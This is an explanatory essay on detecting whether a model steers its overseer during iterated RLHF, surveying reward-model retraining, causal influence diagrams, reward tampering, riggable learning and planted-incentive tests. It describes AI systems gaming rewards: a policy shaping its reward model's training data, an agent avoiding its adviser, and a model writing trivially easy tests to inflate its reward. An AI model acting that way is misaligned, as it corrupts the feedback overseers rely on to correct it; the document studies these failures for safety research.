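# Detecting whether a trained model is steering its overseer's learning

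## What it means for a model to steer the system that evaluates it

Developers train large language models partly on grades. The model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The grader may be a person, a second AI model, or a network trained to imitate people's judgements. Often the grader is still learning too, partly from the answers of the model it grades. A grader that learns this way is an *overseer*.

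A model *steers* its overseer when it changes what the overseer learns. It can do this without planning to, and steering is not necessarily bad. An overseer that has seen a model's latest answers will usually grade them more accurately, which is why developers let it learn from them. But an overseer can also drift toward approving whatever the model tends to produce, and the model's scores may rise in either case.

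### Policies, reward models and preferences

Reinforcement learning trains a model by reward. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. A second network, the *reward model*, reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, $r(x, y)$, that estimates how much people would like that answer.

Raters seldom supply such numbers. They look at two answers and pick one, so the reward model has to recover scores from choices. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_0$ to answer $y_1$ as

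$$P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_0)\big)}$$

Only the gap between the two scores counts. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. To train the reward model, developers adjust its parameters $\phi$ (the numerical weights inside the network) until the choices that raters actually made come out as probable as possible. That means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss

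$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the winning answer, $y_l$ the losing one, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the average runs over the dataset of comparisons. The pull of any one pair on the parameters scales with $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$. A pair that the reward model already ranks correctly by two points pulls with a weight of 0.12, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by two points pulls with 0.88. So the answers that move a reward model most are, other things equal, the ones it currently misjudges. The loss also has no term for reasons. As Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, point out, a comparison records which answer won and never why.

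With a reward model in hand, developers run reinforcement learning against it. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of those that beat expectations. The objective, for a policy with parameters $\theta$, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

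The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

*Best-of-N selection* uses the reward model without retraining the policy. It draws N answers to a prompt, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. The larger N is, the more the chosen answer depends on the reward model's scores, including their errors.

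### The loop of iterated RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, joins these pieces. In its single-round form, raters compare answers once, the reward model trains once, and the policy then optimises against it. *Iterated RLHF* repeats the cycle:

1. The current policy writes a pair of answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. Raters, human or artificial, mark which answer in each pair they prefer.
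3. Developers retrain the reward model on these comparisons, alone or pooled with those of earlier rounds.
4. The policy trains against the new reward model, and the resulting policy writes the answers for the next round.

Wolf and colleagues ran four such rounds with small open models: a policy of 410 million parameters, reward models of 70 and 160 million, and a "gold" reward model of 7 billion in place of human raters. They used the gold model to check whether the policy's training score still tracked the preferences behind it. The mismatch, which researchers call overoptimisation, tended to shrink from round to round, and pooling all the comparisons reduced it a great deal. Some of it remained after the fourth round under every design they tried.

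The loop can also run much faster. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which each iteration adds one prompt and one comparison to the dataset, then updates both the reward model and the policy.

### Exploiting an overseer and changing it

A policy can exploit a reward model even if the reward model is frozen, meaning its parameters stay fixed while the policy trains. The reward model learned from a limited set of answers, and its scores become unreliable as training moves the policy's answers away from that set. High accuracy on a fixed test offers little protection against this. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that do not. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed validation data across the sizes studied, but the ranking often reversed once a policy was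 training against the judges.

The policy cannot, however, change the parameters of a frozen reward model. In the objective above, $\phi$ is then a constant, and the same answer to the same prompt gets the same score throughout training. Retraining the reward model makes $\phi$ a function of $\theta$, because the policy's parameters determine which answers the reward model will learn from. It also matters when the reward model was frozen, since it may stay fixed throughout reinforcement learning but have been trained a week earlier on outputs from the same policy it now scores.

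Frozen overseers remain common. According to *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), the developers of the language model CompassMax-V3-Thinking trained their reward model on a fixed set of preferences and froze it before reinforcement learning began. The experiments in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also update only the policy. But much recent work updates the overseer during training, usually to counter the drift just described. *Cooper* (2025) alternates policy updates with reward-model updates so that the policy has no fixed weakness to exploit. Full retraining at every iteration takes a lot of compute, so *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) updates only the scoring head and an added component that reads the policy's internal activations. At least one released model has also been trained with a changing overseer. Its technical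 report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a critic that developers keep refining on fresh outputs "in lockstep with the policy's evolution".

Sometimes only part of the overseer learns. *EvoLM* (2026) splits the overseer into a rubric generator, which writes grading criteria for each question, and a judge, which applies them. The judge's parameters stay fixed, while the generator learns from pairs of the policy's outputs. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains the generator on cases where its criteria failed to separate varied answers. The policy and generator share the same weights, so every policy update also updates half of the overseer. In *ARCO* (2026), which concerns AI agents on multi-step tasks, the policy and evaluator learn from the same outputs, though the evaluator gets a few rounds to catch up before its scores are used to train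 the policy.

How much room such designs leave for steering seems to depend on where the verdicts come from. The Kimi K2 critic learns from tasks with checkable solutions, so a checker labels the examples that the policy supplies. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no outside labels once the initial reward model exists. The reward model sorts the policy's new answers into good and bad by comparing its own score for each with its own estimate of the average, then trains on the result. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0 to 77.3, so the loop can do some good. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, an ordinary step toward higher reward raises the reward model's training loss, net of a penalty on drift. By pursuing reward, the policy therefore selects what the reward model trains on next. In principle, though, a wrong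 score at one step can become a training label at the next, with no external check to catch it.

### Through the data and through beliefs

A model can influence its overseer through training data or through beliefs. In the first case, the model's answers enter a training set, and training on that set changes the overseer's parameters. In the second, a person or a model judge reads the answers and judges differently afterwards, without a training run.

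Hahm and colleagues give an unusually clear example of the data route. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, so that when a prompt contained the words "can you", its better answers tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones did not. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. Even so, in 41.21% of the pairs the winner contained the keyword and the loser did not, while the reverse was true in only 0.12%. The reward model trained on these pairs gave the keyword version the higher score in 76.9% of new, matched pairs. With this reward model, reinforcement learning raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19.4% to nearly all of them, and best-of-16 selection raised it from 20% to 60%.

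The researchers deliberately introduced the correlation, so the experiment doesn't measure how often one arises by itself. It does isolate the route of influence, because the reward model's preferences changed while the rater's stayed the same.

A model's influence on its overseer's beliefs is harder to study. A rater who reads two hundred confident answers on a medical question may come to believe them, and will then grade the next one accordingly. A model judge with fixed parameters can shift in a similar way if earlier outputs stay in its context, but only for as long as they stay there. Freezing a judge therefore prevents influence through its training data but not through what it reads while judging. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys how policies come to treat a judge as a "manipulable object", but some of the patterns it lists, such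 as exploiting blind spots, rely on a weakness the judge already has and need not change the judge. The two kinds of influence can also combine, since a rater whose beliefs have changed will produce different labels, which a reward model then learns from.

### Effect, incentive and aim

Suppose a pupil, Ana, writes lively essays in short sentences, and by spring her teacher has begun to mark long sentences down across the whole class. This example separates an effect, an incentive and an aim. The *effect* is that the teacher's marking changed because of Ana's essays. Ana has an *incentive* if changing the marking would get her better marks, which it would if the same teacher marks her essays all year but not if an outside examiner takes over. She has the *aim* only if she writes short sentences in order to change how the teacher marks.

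The effect, the incentive and the aim can each occur without the others. Ana probably just writes that way, so the effect and the incentive are present but the aim is missing. A classmate who tries to win the teacher over and fails has the aim without the effect. Another classmate's careless spelling makes the teacher stricter about spelling, so he has an effect on the teacher that goes against his own interest.

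In the keyword experiment, the policy caused the reward model to change, but the reinforcement learning that followed rewarded the policy only for its scores under a fixed reward model, not for the changes it had caused. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) observes that even inside the iterated loop, standard algorithms such as PPO treat the reward model as static at each update. The training problem as a whole can therefore contain an incentive to steer that the algorithm does not take into account. A record of how the reward model changed is evidence of an effect, but determining whether there was also an incentive or an aim requires other kinds of evidence.

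### The overseer that never existed

Even the effect is hard to establish. Saying that a model changed its overseer means comparing that overseer with a *baseline* overseer, the one that would have resulted without the model's influence. Nobody ever observes that baseline, just as nobody observes a version of Ana's teacher who never read her essays. A training run yields only one sequence of reward models, each shaped by answers from earlier policies.

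Comparing one round's reward model with the next is a poor way to tell whether the model is steering it. In Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiment, the reward model changed every round and generally improved, so a test that flagged any change would have flagged every round. Some of the change was also due to chance, because each new reward model started from a randomly initialised output layer. Developers can make a better comparison by retraining the reward model on other data, but they can't do the same with a human rater, because they can't restore the rater's state of mind from before reading the outputs.

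Researchers have tried four approaches to the problem. One is to draw a causal diagram of the training process and check whether the policy could gain reward by influencing the overseer. Another is to place the learning algorithm in a small test environment with a planted incentive to shift the overseer, and see whether its behaviour follows the incentive. A more direct approach is to estimate the missing baseline, for instance by retraining the overseer on altered data, and measure how far the actual overseer is from it. The fourth is to differentiate the policy's expected reward through the overseer's next update and isolate the parameter-steering term, which is the part of the gradient that comes from the policy's effect on the reward model's future parameters.

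## The view that incentives can be read from a causal diagram

Drawing a causal diagram is the only one of the four approaches that needs no trained model. Whether a policy has an incentive to steer depends on what its answers can change in the training set-up and whether those changes affect its reward. Developers choose most of that set-up, so they can write down what affects what and look for a path from the policy's answers, through the overseer's learning, to a later score. If there is no such path, steering cannot increase the policy's reward, and developers can know this without estimating a baseline overseer.

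The argument is strongest for models more capable than today's. A behavioural test may find nothing because the current model is too weak to discover a way of steering that benefits it, so developers can infer little about its successor from that result. If the causal diagram contains no route by which steering could benefit the model, greater capability will not add one. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, look for training designs with this property. They do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, because a capable enough system may find ways around most defences.

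### Nodes, arrows and the path test

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph with three kinds of node. Chance nodes, drawn as circles, represent facts about the world. Decision nodes, drawn as squares, represent choices, and utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, represent whatever training maximises. An arrow into a decision node shows information available when the choice is made. Any other arrow means that the node at its tail can affect the node at its head. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting node.

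Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, apply these diagrams to a system that recommends posts. The system chooses a post $D$, the post shifts the user's opinion $O$, and both affect the clicks $U$ that serve as reward. To find out whether the system has an incentive to control the opinion, they keep the post it would choose anyway, but give the user the opinion that some other post $d$ would have produced. If the expected reward changes, the system has an *instrumental control incentive* on the opinion. For any variable $X$, the condition is that every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

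$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D]$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_D$ is what the policy observes before choosing, and $U_{X_d}$ is the reward when $X$ alone takes the value that $d$ would have given it.

Suppose an apolitical post gets a click 50% of the time and a political post gets one 60% of the time. If the user's opinion stayed as the apolitical post would have left it, the political post would get a click only 40% of the time. The political post is therefore the better choice only because of its effect on the user's opinion.

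A theorem in the same paper makes such numbers unnecessary. A diagram with a single decision admits a control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to $X$ and on to a utility node. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect the reward, so the two expectations are equal whatever the probabilities. With one, the expectations differ for at least some probabilities that fit the diagram. They may still be equal under the actual probabilities, since users might click on the same posts whatever their opinions. A path therefore means that an incentive is possible but not certain, which is why the reward-tampering analysis by Everitt and colleagues uses diagrams only to rule incentives out.

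### A policy that feeds its own reward model

Two rounds of iterated RLHF are enough to apply the test to a learning overseer. Let the squares $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be the answers that the policy writes in each round, and the diamonds $R_1$ and $R_2$ their scores. Circles stand for the reward model's parameters in each round, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, for the raters' preferences $H$, and for the comparisons $C_1$ that raters make in round one. Each score depends on the answers and on the reward model then in force, so $Y_1$ and $\phi_1$ point to $R_1$, while $Y_2$ and $\phi_2$ point to $R_2$. The comparisons depend on what raters prefer and what they read, so $H$ and $Y_1$ both point to $C_1$. Retraining adds an arrow from $C_1$ to $\phi_2$, and the diagram now contains the path

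$$Y_1 \rightarrow C_1 \rightarrow \phi_2 \rightarrow R_2$$

The test therefore flags the retrained reward model as something the policy may have an incentive to control.

Freezing the reward model removes the arrow from $C_1$ to $\phi_2$, which breaks the path. Training the first-round answers on $R_1$ alone keeps every arrow, but $R_2$ no longer counts as utility for $Y_1$, so the path leads to no reward that matters for that decision. This is roughly the case with PPO, which treats the reward model as static at each update. The policy can still change the reward model, but gains nothing within that update by doing so. If the developers instead draw one square for the policy's parameters across both rounds and count both scores, the path again leads to a reward that counts. Both drawings can describe the same training run, and choosing between them requires knowing what the optimisation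 responds to, including any selection among finished runs by their final scores.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of analysis to design a training method for language models. The method trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which is a forecast of how useful the action will be. The paper uses the diagram to show that a policy trained this way has a control incentive on the current state, reward and approval but on nothing later, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning also creates a control incentive on all later states and rewards.

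In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests. Its measured reward rose, but its code did poorly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code. As in iterated RLHF, an action changed a criterion that determined a later reward, although no overseer learned anything in this experiment. When the researchers let approval depend on the outcomes of actions, which puts the missing arrow back, multi-step exploits could return. MONA also leaves one incentive in place by design. Approval depends on the overseer's opinion of the action, so the policy still gains if it can make a human rater overrate the action.

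### Reward tampering and its remedies

Everitt and colleagues study the general problem, in which actions can alter whatever computes the reward. The reward at time $t$ is $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world and $\Theta_t$ the parameters of the current reward function. A separate $\Theta_*$ represents the reward function the user intends. An action can raise later reward by improving the state, which is the task, or by changing $\Theta$. They call changing $\Theta$ *reward function tampering*, which includes influencing the feedback that trains the reward function.

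The running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. The user corrects it if the agent visits, and the agent can also change the settings itself by standing on certain squares. An agent that maximises observed reward sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then pushes all of them into the goal area.

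One remedy is *current-reward-function optimisation*. The agent judges all future states by the reward function in force when it chooses an action, so its objective at time $k$ is the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$ over later times. Its behaviour then depends on how it plans. An agent that foresees its later self pursuing a different reward function has reason to protect the present one, so it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that plans as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions does not avoid the user or change the settings, and it eventually gathers diamonds. PPO inside the iterated loop resembles this second agent. The guarantee holds only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions, and if reward depends on the state and not on the reward function's own later parameters. A reward model that also selects which answers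 raters see next would violate the first condition.

*Direct learning* makes the intended reward function, $\Theta_*$, the objective. No action can change $\Theta_*$, and the user's feedback is only evidence about it. The agent's one remaining incentive is to make that evidence more informative, which is usually welcome, though the paper notes that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user. The weak point is the formula that links feedback to intentions. The designer has to supply it, because nobody observes $\Theta_*$ and so the formula cannot be learned from data. The Bradley-Terry model is one such formula, and it has no term for whether the policy's earlier answers have persuaded the rater.

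The *counterfactual* remedy avoids that difficulty. The agent maximises the reward function that would have resulted if some fixed, safe policy had acted instead. For a language model, this could mean a reward model trained on answers from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Developers then need a good estimate of the baseline overseer after all. The agent may also ignore genuine corrections that would not have come up under the safe policy. This is a serious drawback here because iterated RLHF exists largely to collect raters' objections to answers that only the current policy writes.

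### Learning that a policy cannot rig

Direct learning and the counterfactual remedy are both forms of *uninfluenceable* learning, a term from Armstrong, Leike and colleagues' *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). They study an agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it, and they define two conditions on the learning process.

A process is *unriggable* if the expected learned reward function is the same whatever the agent does. Write $e(h)$ for the average reward function learned after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. Then

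$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h)$$

must not depend on the policy $\pi$, and the same must hold from any point partway through. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment $\mu$ alone settle which reward function is right, so that the agent's experience serves only to reveal them:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Suppose a model may ask one of two raters which reward function to adopt, and adopts the answer. Rater A endorses $R_1$ with probability 0.8 and otherwise endorses $R_2$. Rater B endorses $R_1$ with probability 0.3. The expected learned reward function is

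$$0.8R_1 + 0.2R_2 \ \text{ after asking A}, \qquad 0.3R_1 + 0.7R_2 \ \text{ after asking B}$$

The two differ, so the process is riggable. If $R_1$ is easy to satisfy and yields a reward of 10, while $R_2$ yields 1, the expected reward is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 1 = 8.2$ for asking A and 3.7 for asking B. The model does better by asking A even if A is the worse judge. If asking A reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions, its expected reward is still 7.2, so the model still asks A, although asking B would now yield more under either function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never chooses an option that is worse under every reward function, and that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads to such a choice.

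If both raters instead endorse $R_1$ with probability 0.8, independently of each other, the process becomes unriggable, because the expectation is the same whichever rater is asked. It is still influenceable, because the raters disagree 32% of the time, and in those cases the choice of rater decides what the model learns. Asking either rater reveals a settled fact only if A and B always agree. Alternatively, developers can stipulate that the right reward function is whatever A would have said, so that asking B gives at most evidence about A.

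Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse is not always true, but for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of possible environments, with the same expected rewards and therefore the same optimal behaviour. The difference still matters in practice, because an agent can gain by influencing an unriggable process. In an example from the same paper, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess and which side must win for the agent to be rewarded. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward function remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent gains by swapping because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

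An agent with a riggable learning process can also learn to avoid its overseer. In a gridworld version with two parents as advisers, both parents would have recommended the poorly paid career. Until the agent asked one of them, it treated both careers as equally likely to be right. It learned not to ask and to go directly to the better-paid career, which gave it an apparent value of 4.9 but a true value of −0.1.

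An overseer can still learn from the policy's outputs. Under an uninfluenceable process, different answers may reveal different things about what raters want, and the only requirement is that the average verdict not depend on which answers the policy gives. Fitting a reward model by gradient descent does not guarantee this. In Hahm and colleagues' keyword experiment, the learned verdict changed although the rater's preferences had not. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

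### Leaving one path out of the objective

If the overseer has to stay open to influence, developers can still change what training gives the policy credit for. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world *delicate* if a good reward for it is hard to write and deliberate action can easily damage it. Examples include a person's political beliefs and the machinery that computes reward. A *path-specific objective* counts an action's effects on reward along every path except those through the delicate part. To do this, training scores each action as if the delicate state $Z$ had developed as it would have under some default action. The diagram for this objective has no path from the action through $Z$, which removes the control incentive on $Z$.

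In their example, an agent is heading for an ice cream. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is standing on the short route, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects the 10. A path-specific agent evaluates the short route as though the person were still there, which would give it no reward, so it takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short route. The agent responds to the delicate state, here the person's position, but has no incentive to change it. In RLHF, a policy with such an objective could adapt to a retrained reward model without getting credit for having shifted it.

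The framework covers several earlier remedies, which differ mainly in the default they use. Freezing a model of the user's preferences holds $Z$ at its starting value, while the counterfactual remedy lets $Z$ develop under a default policy. Beyond a single time step, even experiments cannot identify path-specific effects without further assumptions. Those assumptions are easier to justify in a simulator than with people.

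A more basic limit is that removing an incentive protects the delicate state only if that state is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. In a simulated recommender system, users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed this drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. A reward model that picks up a keyword from its training data does not seem very stable in this sense.

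### When the drawing is wrong

The most damaging objection to the method comes from some of its own developers. To stop a recommender from manipulating users' opinions, *Agent Incentives* proposed rewarding it for clicks predicted from each user's original opinions. In the redrawn diagram, the opinions that the posts produce do not affect the reward, so the test finds no incentive to manipulate them. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, including Everitt, 2022) points out that the same diagram fits two different systems, one whose click predictor learned from past users already influenced by recommendations and one whose predictor did not. In the first, people's reactions to recommendations shape the predictions and therefore what the recommender learns to do. *Agent Incentives* had warned that the predictor must leave out such influence, but the diagram cannot show whether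 it does.

The diagram omits each node's *mechanism*, the rule by which the node responds to its causes. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path test is reliable only when no mechanism, other than those of the decisions, depends on another. A diagram of a retrained reward model fails this condition if it shows only answers and scores, because the rule that turns answers into scores depends on the policy. Drawing $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ as separate nodes, as above, shows this dependence. Developers who froze their reward model before reinforcement learning might well leave the dependence out, even if they had trained the reward model on the same policy's outputs.

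The same paper describes a kind of influence that its method does not yet handle, in which one agent's decision rule changes another's and the first agent gains reward through the second's choices. A policy and its overseer can be two such agents. The paper considers only agents that do not exploit this influence, and it leaves open which learners do.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that even a correct diagram cannot compare the strength of two incentives. For example, a path to later reward runs through both the Kimi K2 critic, which has checkable tasks, and a reward model that labels its own training data. Almost any overseer that keeps learning will fail the test if later scores count.

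### From the set-up to the trained model

The utility node represents what training maximises, but a trained model may pursue something else. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by using one diagram for the true environment and another for the model's beliefs about it. In its example, a model learns to say whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer who makes no mistakes during training. The model may learn to report correctness or to predict the engineer's label. Both earn full reward in training, and their answers differ only on code whose flaws the engineer would miss. The paper proves that a training method that does not distinguish between equally capable models may produce either one. Two models trained in the same set-up, and so described by the same diagram, can therefore relate to their overseer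 quite differently.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives the best argument for inferring that a model is safe from a diagram that shows no incentive to steer. It proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. A missing path would then rule out the aim of steering as well as the incentive, provided that the utility node represents the model's actual goal, but the training set-up does not settle whether it does. Farquhar and colleagues accept a similar limit in the MONA paper. Their method removes an incentive that reinforcement learning would create, but a model might still pursue exploits for reasons that come from elsewhere in its training. A model may also never learn to pursue an incentive that is present, and finding out whether it does requires testing the learning algorithm.

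Defenders can concede most of this and still find the diagram useful. Everitt and colleagues reply in *Agent Incentives* that developers often know the causal structure because they designed it. For instance, their training code determines whether an update counts later scores. Drawing the diagram also makes assumptions explicit, such as the condition that a reward function should affect the world only through the agent's actions. This reply is convincing for influence through training data, where developers build the whole pipeline, but much less convincing for influence on a rater's beliefs, because nobody designed the rater.

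### Inferring the diagram

The path test applies to diagrams with a single decision. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) presents multi-agent influence diagrams, which represent several agents whose choices respond to one another's. An overseer could be one of these agents, but someone still has to draw the diagram.

Kenton and colleagues start from experiments instead. In their simplest example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right for cheese, and it usually slides the way it chose. An experimenter changes one mechanism, such as how slippery the ice is or where the cheese tends to be, and lets the mouse learn about the change. If the mouse's decision rule adapts, the experimenter draws an arrow from the changed mechanism to that rule. The experimenter repeats this for each pair of mechanisms, holding the others fixed, and then cuts variables off from their effects to find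 which ones matter in themselves. This procedure recovers the correct diagram under five stated assumptions.

For a policy and its reward model, the analogous experiment would alter how the reward model responds to new comparisons, retrain the policy under each version, and check whether the policy's behaviour adapts. That seems feasible with small models in simulation. With a large language model, each version requires a full training run, and with a human rater, nobody can reset how the rater responds to new comparisons.

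## The view that the learning algorithm should be tested with a planted incentive

Two learning algorithms can respond differently to the same incentive, so researchers run each one in a small environment where a learner would score better by changing its own future inputs. Because they planted the incentive, they know how large it is and what behavior would show that a learner is following it.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced this kind of test. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in the data a learner receives that the learner itself causes. A crash predictor trained on summer data will receive different data when winter brings snowy roads, but the predictor did not cause that change. A working collision alarm changes its own data, because drivers who hear it avoid crashing. That shift is welcome, but it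 is less welcome if a news recommender becomes more accurate by making its readers more predictable. A policy that changes its own reward model also causes this kind of shift, because the scores it learns from next depend on what it wrote before.

Other researchers study the same kind of shift for different reasons. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys a field that looks for algorithms whose models do well on the data they themselves bring about. By that standard, a recommender that narrowed its readers' tastes and then predicted them perfectly could count as a success. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) studies the shift that arises when language models train on generated text, an effect that need not involve any incentive. Krueger and colleagues ask whether a learner will exploit the shift when its designers do not want it to.

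### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. They call it *revealed* to a learner that would acquire the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* from a learner that would not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

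Suppose some readers of a news site are harder to predict than others. The recommender then has an incentive to drive them away, and a causal diagram with the right arrows would show that this incentive may be present. A myopic algorithm, which gives a recommendation no credit for its effect on later readers, may hide the incentive. Even if a different algorithm reveals it, the recommender may fail to pursue it because working out which articles repel which readers is too hard.

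A learner can pursue an incentive without having an aim. One of the learners below can do so even though it consists of a single number.

A learner may fail to pursue an incentive because it lacks capacity or data, or by chance. Krueger and colleagues therefore made their environments so simple that they could expect a learner to pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these environments *unit tests*, a programmer's term for a small check on one piece of code.

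### A prediction that makes the next one easier

In the supervised-learning test, the learner predicts two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. The variance of $y_2$ is always 1. The variance of $y_1$ is normally $\sigma^2$, but it drops to zero for one step whenever the learner's previous prediction for $y_2$ was above 0.5.

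Take $\sigma^2 = 1$. The expected squared error of a prediction is the variance of the target plus the squared distance between the prediction and the target's average. Summed over both targets, the cost per step is

$$\text{honest: } 1 + 1 = 2, \qquad \text{cheating: } 0 + (1 + 0.5^2) = 1.25$$

where the cheat always predicts just over 0.5 for $y_2$. On the step where it begins, cheating costs 2.25, because $y_1$ still varies. Each later step is then cheaper by 0.75.

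Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, passed this test because the gradient it follows has no term for how the prediction affects $y_1$ on the next step. If the learner predicts $\hat{y}_2$, the average gradient of the current loss is $2\hat{y}_2$, which always pulls the prediction back toward zero.

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which tunes a learning algorithm's settings by training many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it ranks the learners by performance, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly perturbs settings such as the learning rate. Training each learner is the *inner loop*, and selecting among learners is the *outer loop*. A learner whose prediction for $y_2$ has risen above 0.5 tends to have a lower loss at the end of the interval,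 so the outer loop tends to copy it. With large populations, learners often ended up making the cheating prediction, although the loss function was unchanged.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The reinforcement-learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the other player is the agent's own previous action. The rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
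| Defected on the previous step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the previous step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns the agent 1/2 more than cooperating on the current step, but cooperating adds 1 to the next step's reward. Constant defection earns −1/2 per step, while constant cooperation earns 0. An agent that gives the next reward more than half the weight of the current one does better by cooperating. The researchers set that weight, the *discount factor*, to zero, so an agent that behaves as its designers specified will defect. Cooperation counts as failure because the agent gives up reward now to improve its later situation.

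The same payoffs could apply to a policy and its reward model. Suppose a phrase lowers an answer's score by 1/2, but a reward model retrained on answers containing the phrase adds 1 to every score in the next round. A policy trained only on current scores should learn to leave the phrase out. If it keeps using the phrase, the training procedure has somehow given it credit for its effect on the next reward model.

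Krueger and colleagues first trained the agent with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. The policy was a single number $\theta$ that set the probability of defecting. REINFORCE passed, and for this test one can derive why. Averaged over the agent's choice of action $a$, the update is

$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\big] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(\text{cooperate})$$

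The bonus for cooperating on the previous step cancels out because the agent receives it whichever action it takes now. What remains always makes cooperation less likely.

The derivation also settles a doubt that Carlsmith raised in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, part of the report *Scheming AIs* (2023). Carlsmith wondered whether an agent that finds itself in an unexpectedly good situation might be reinforced for the policy that led there. With REINFORCE, a single update can have that effect by chance, but the average update cannot, provided that the agent draws each action from its current policy.

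Population-based training failed this test too, most often with large populations and short intervals. Some runs of Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, also failed. This was more surprising because those runs had no outer loop and a discount factor of zero.

### How a myopic learner comes to invest

Krueger and colleagues propose two explanations and test each with a separate control experiment. One explanation is that the outer loop optimises over a longer period than the inner loop. To isolate this, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over the whole interval. Agents then learned to cooperate only if the interval was longer than one step, and so could include both an act of cooperation and its later reward.

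Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even with an interval of one step. The proposed explanation is that an agent's present policy correlates with its present situation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it is probably receiving the benefit.

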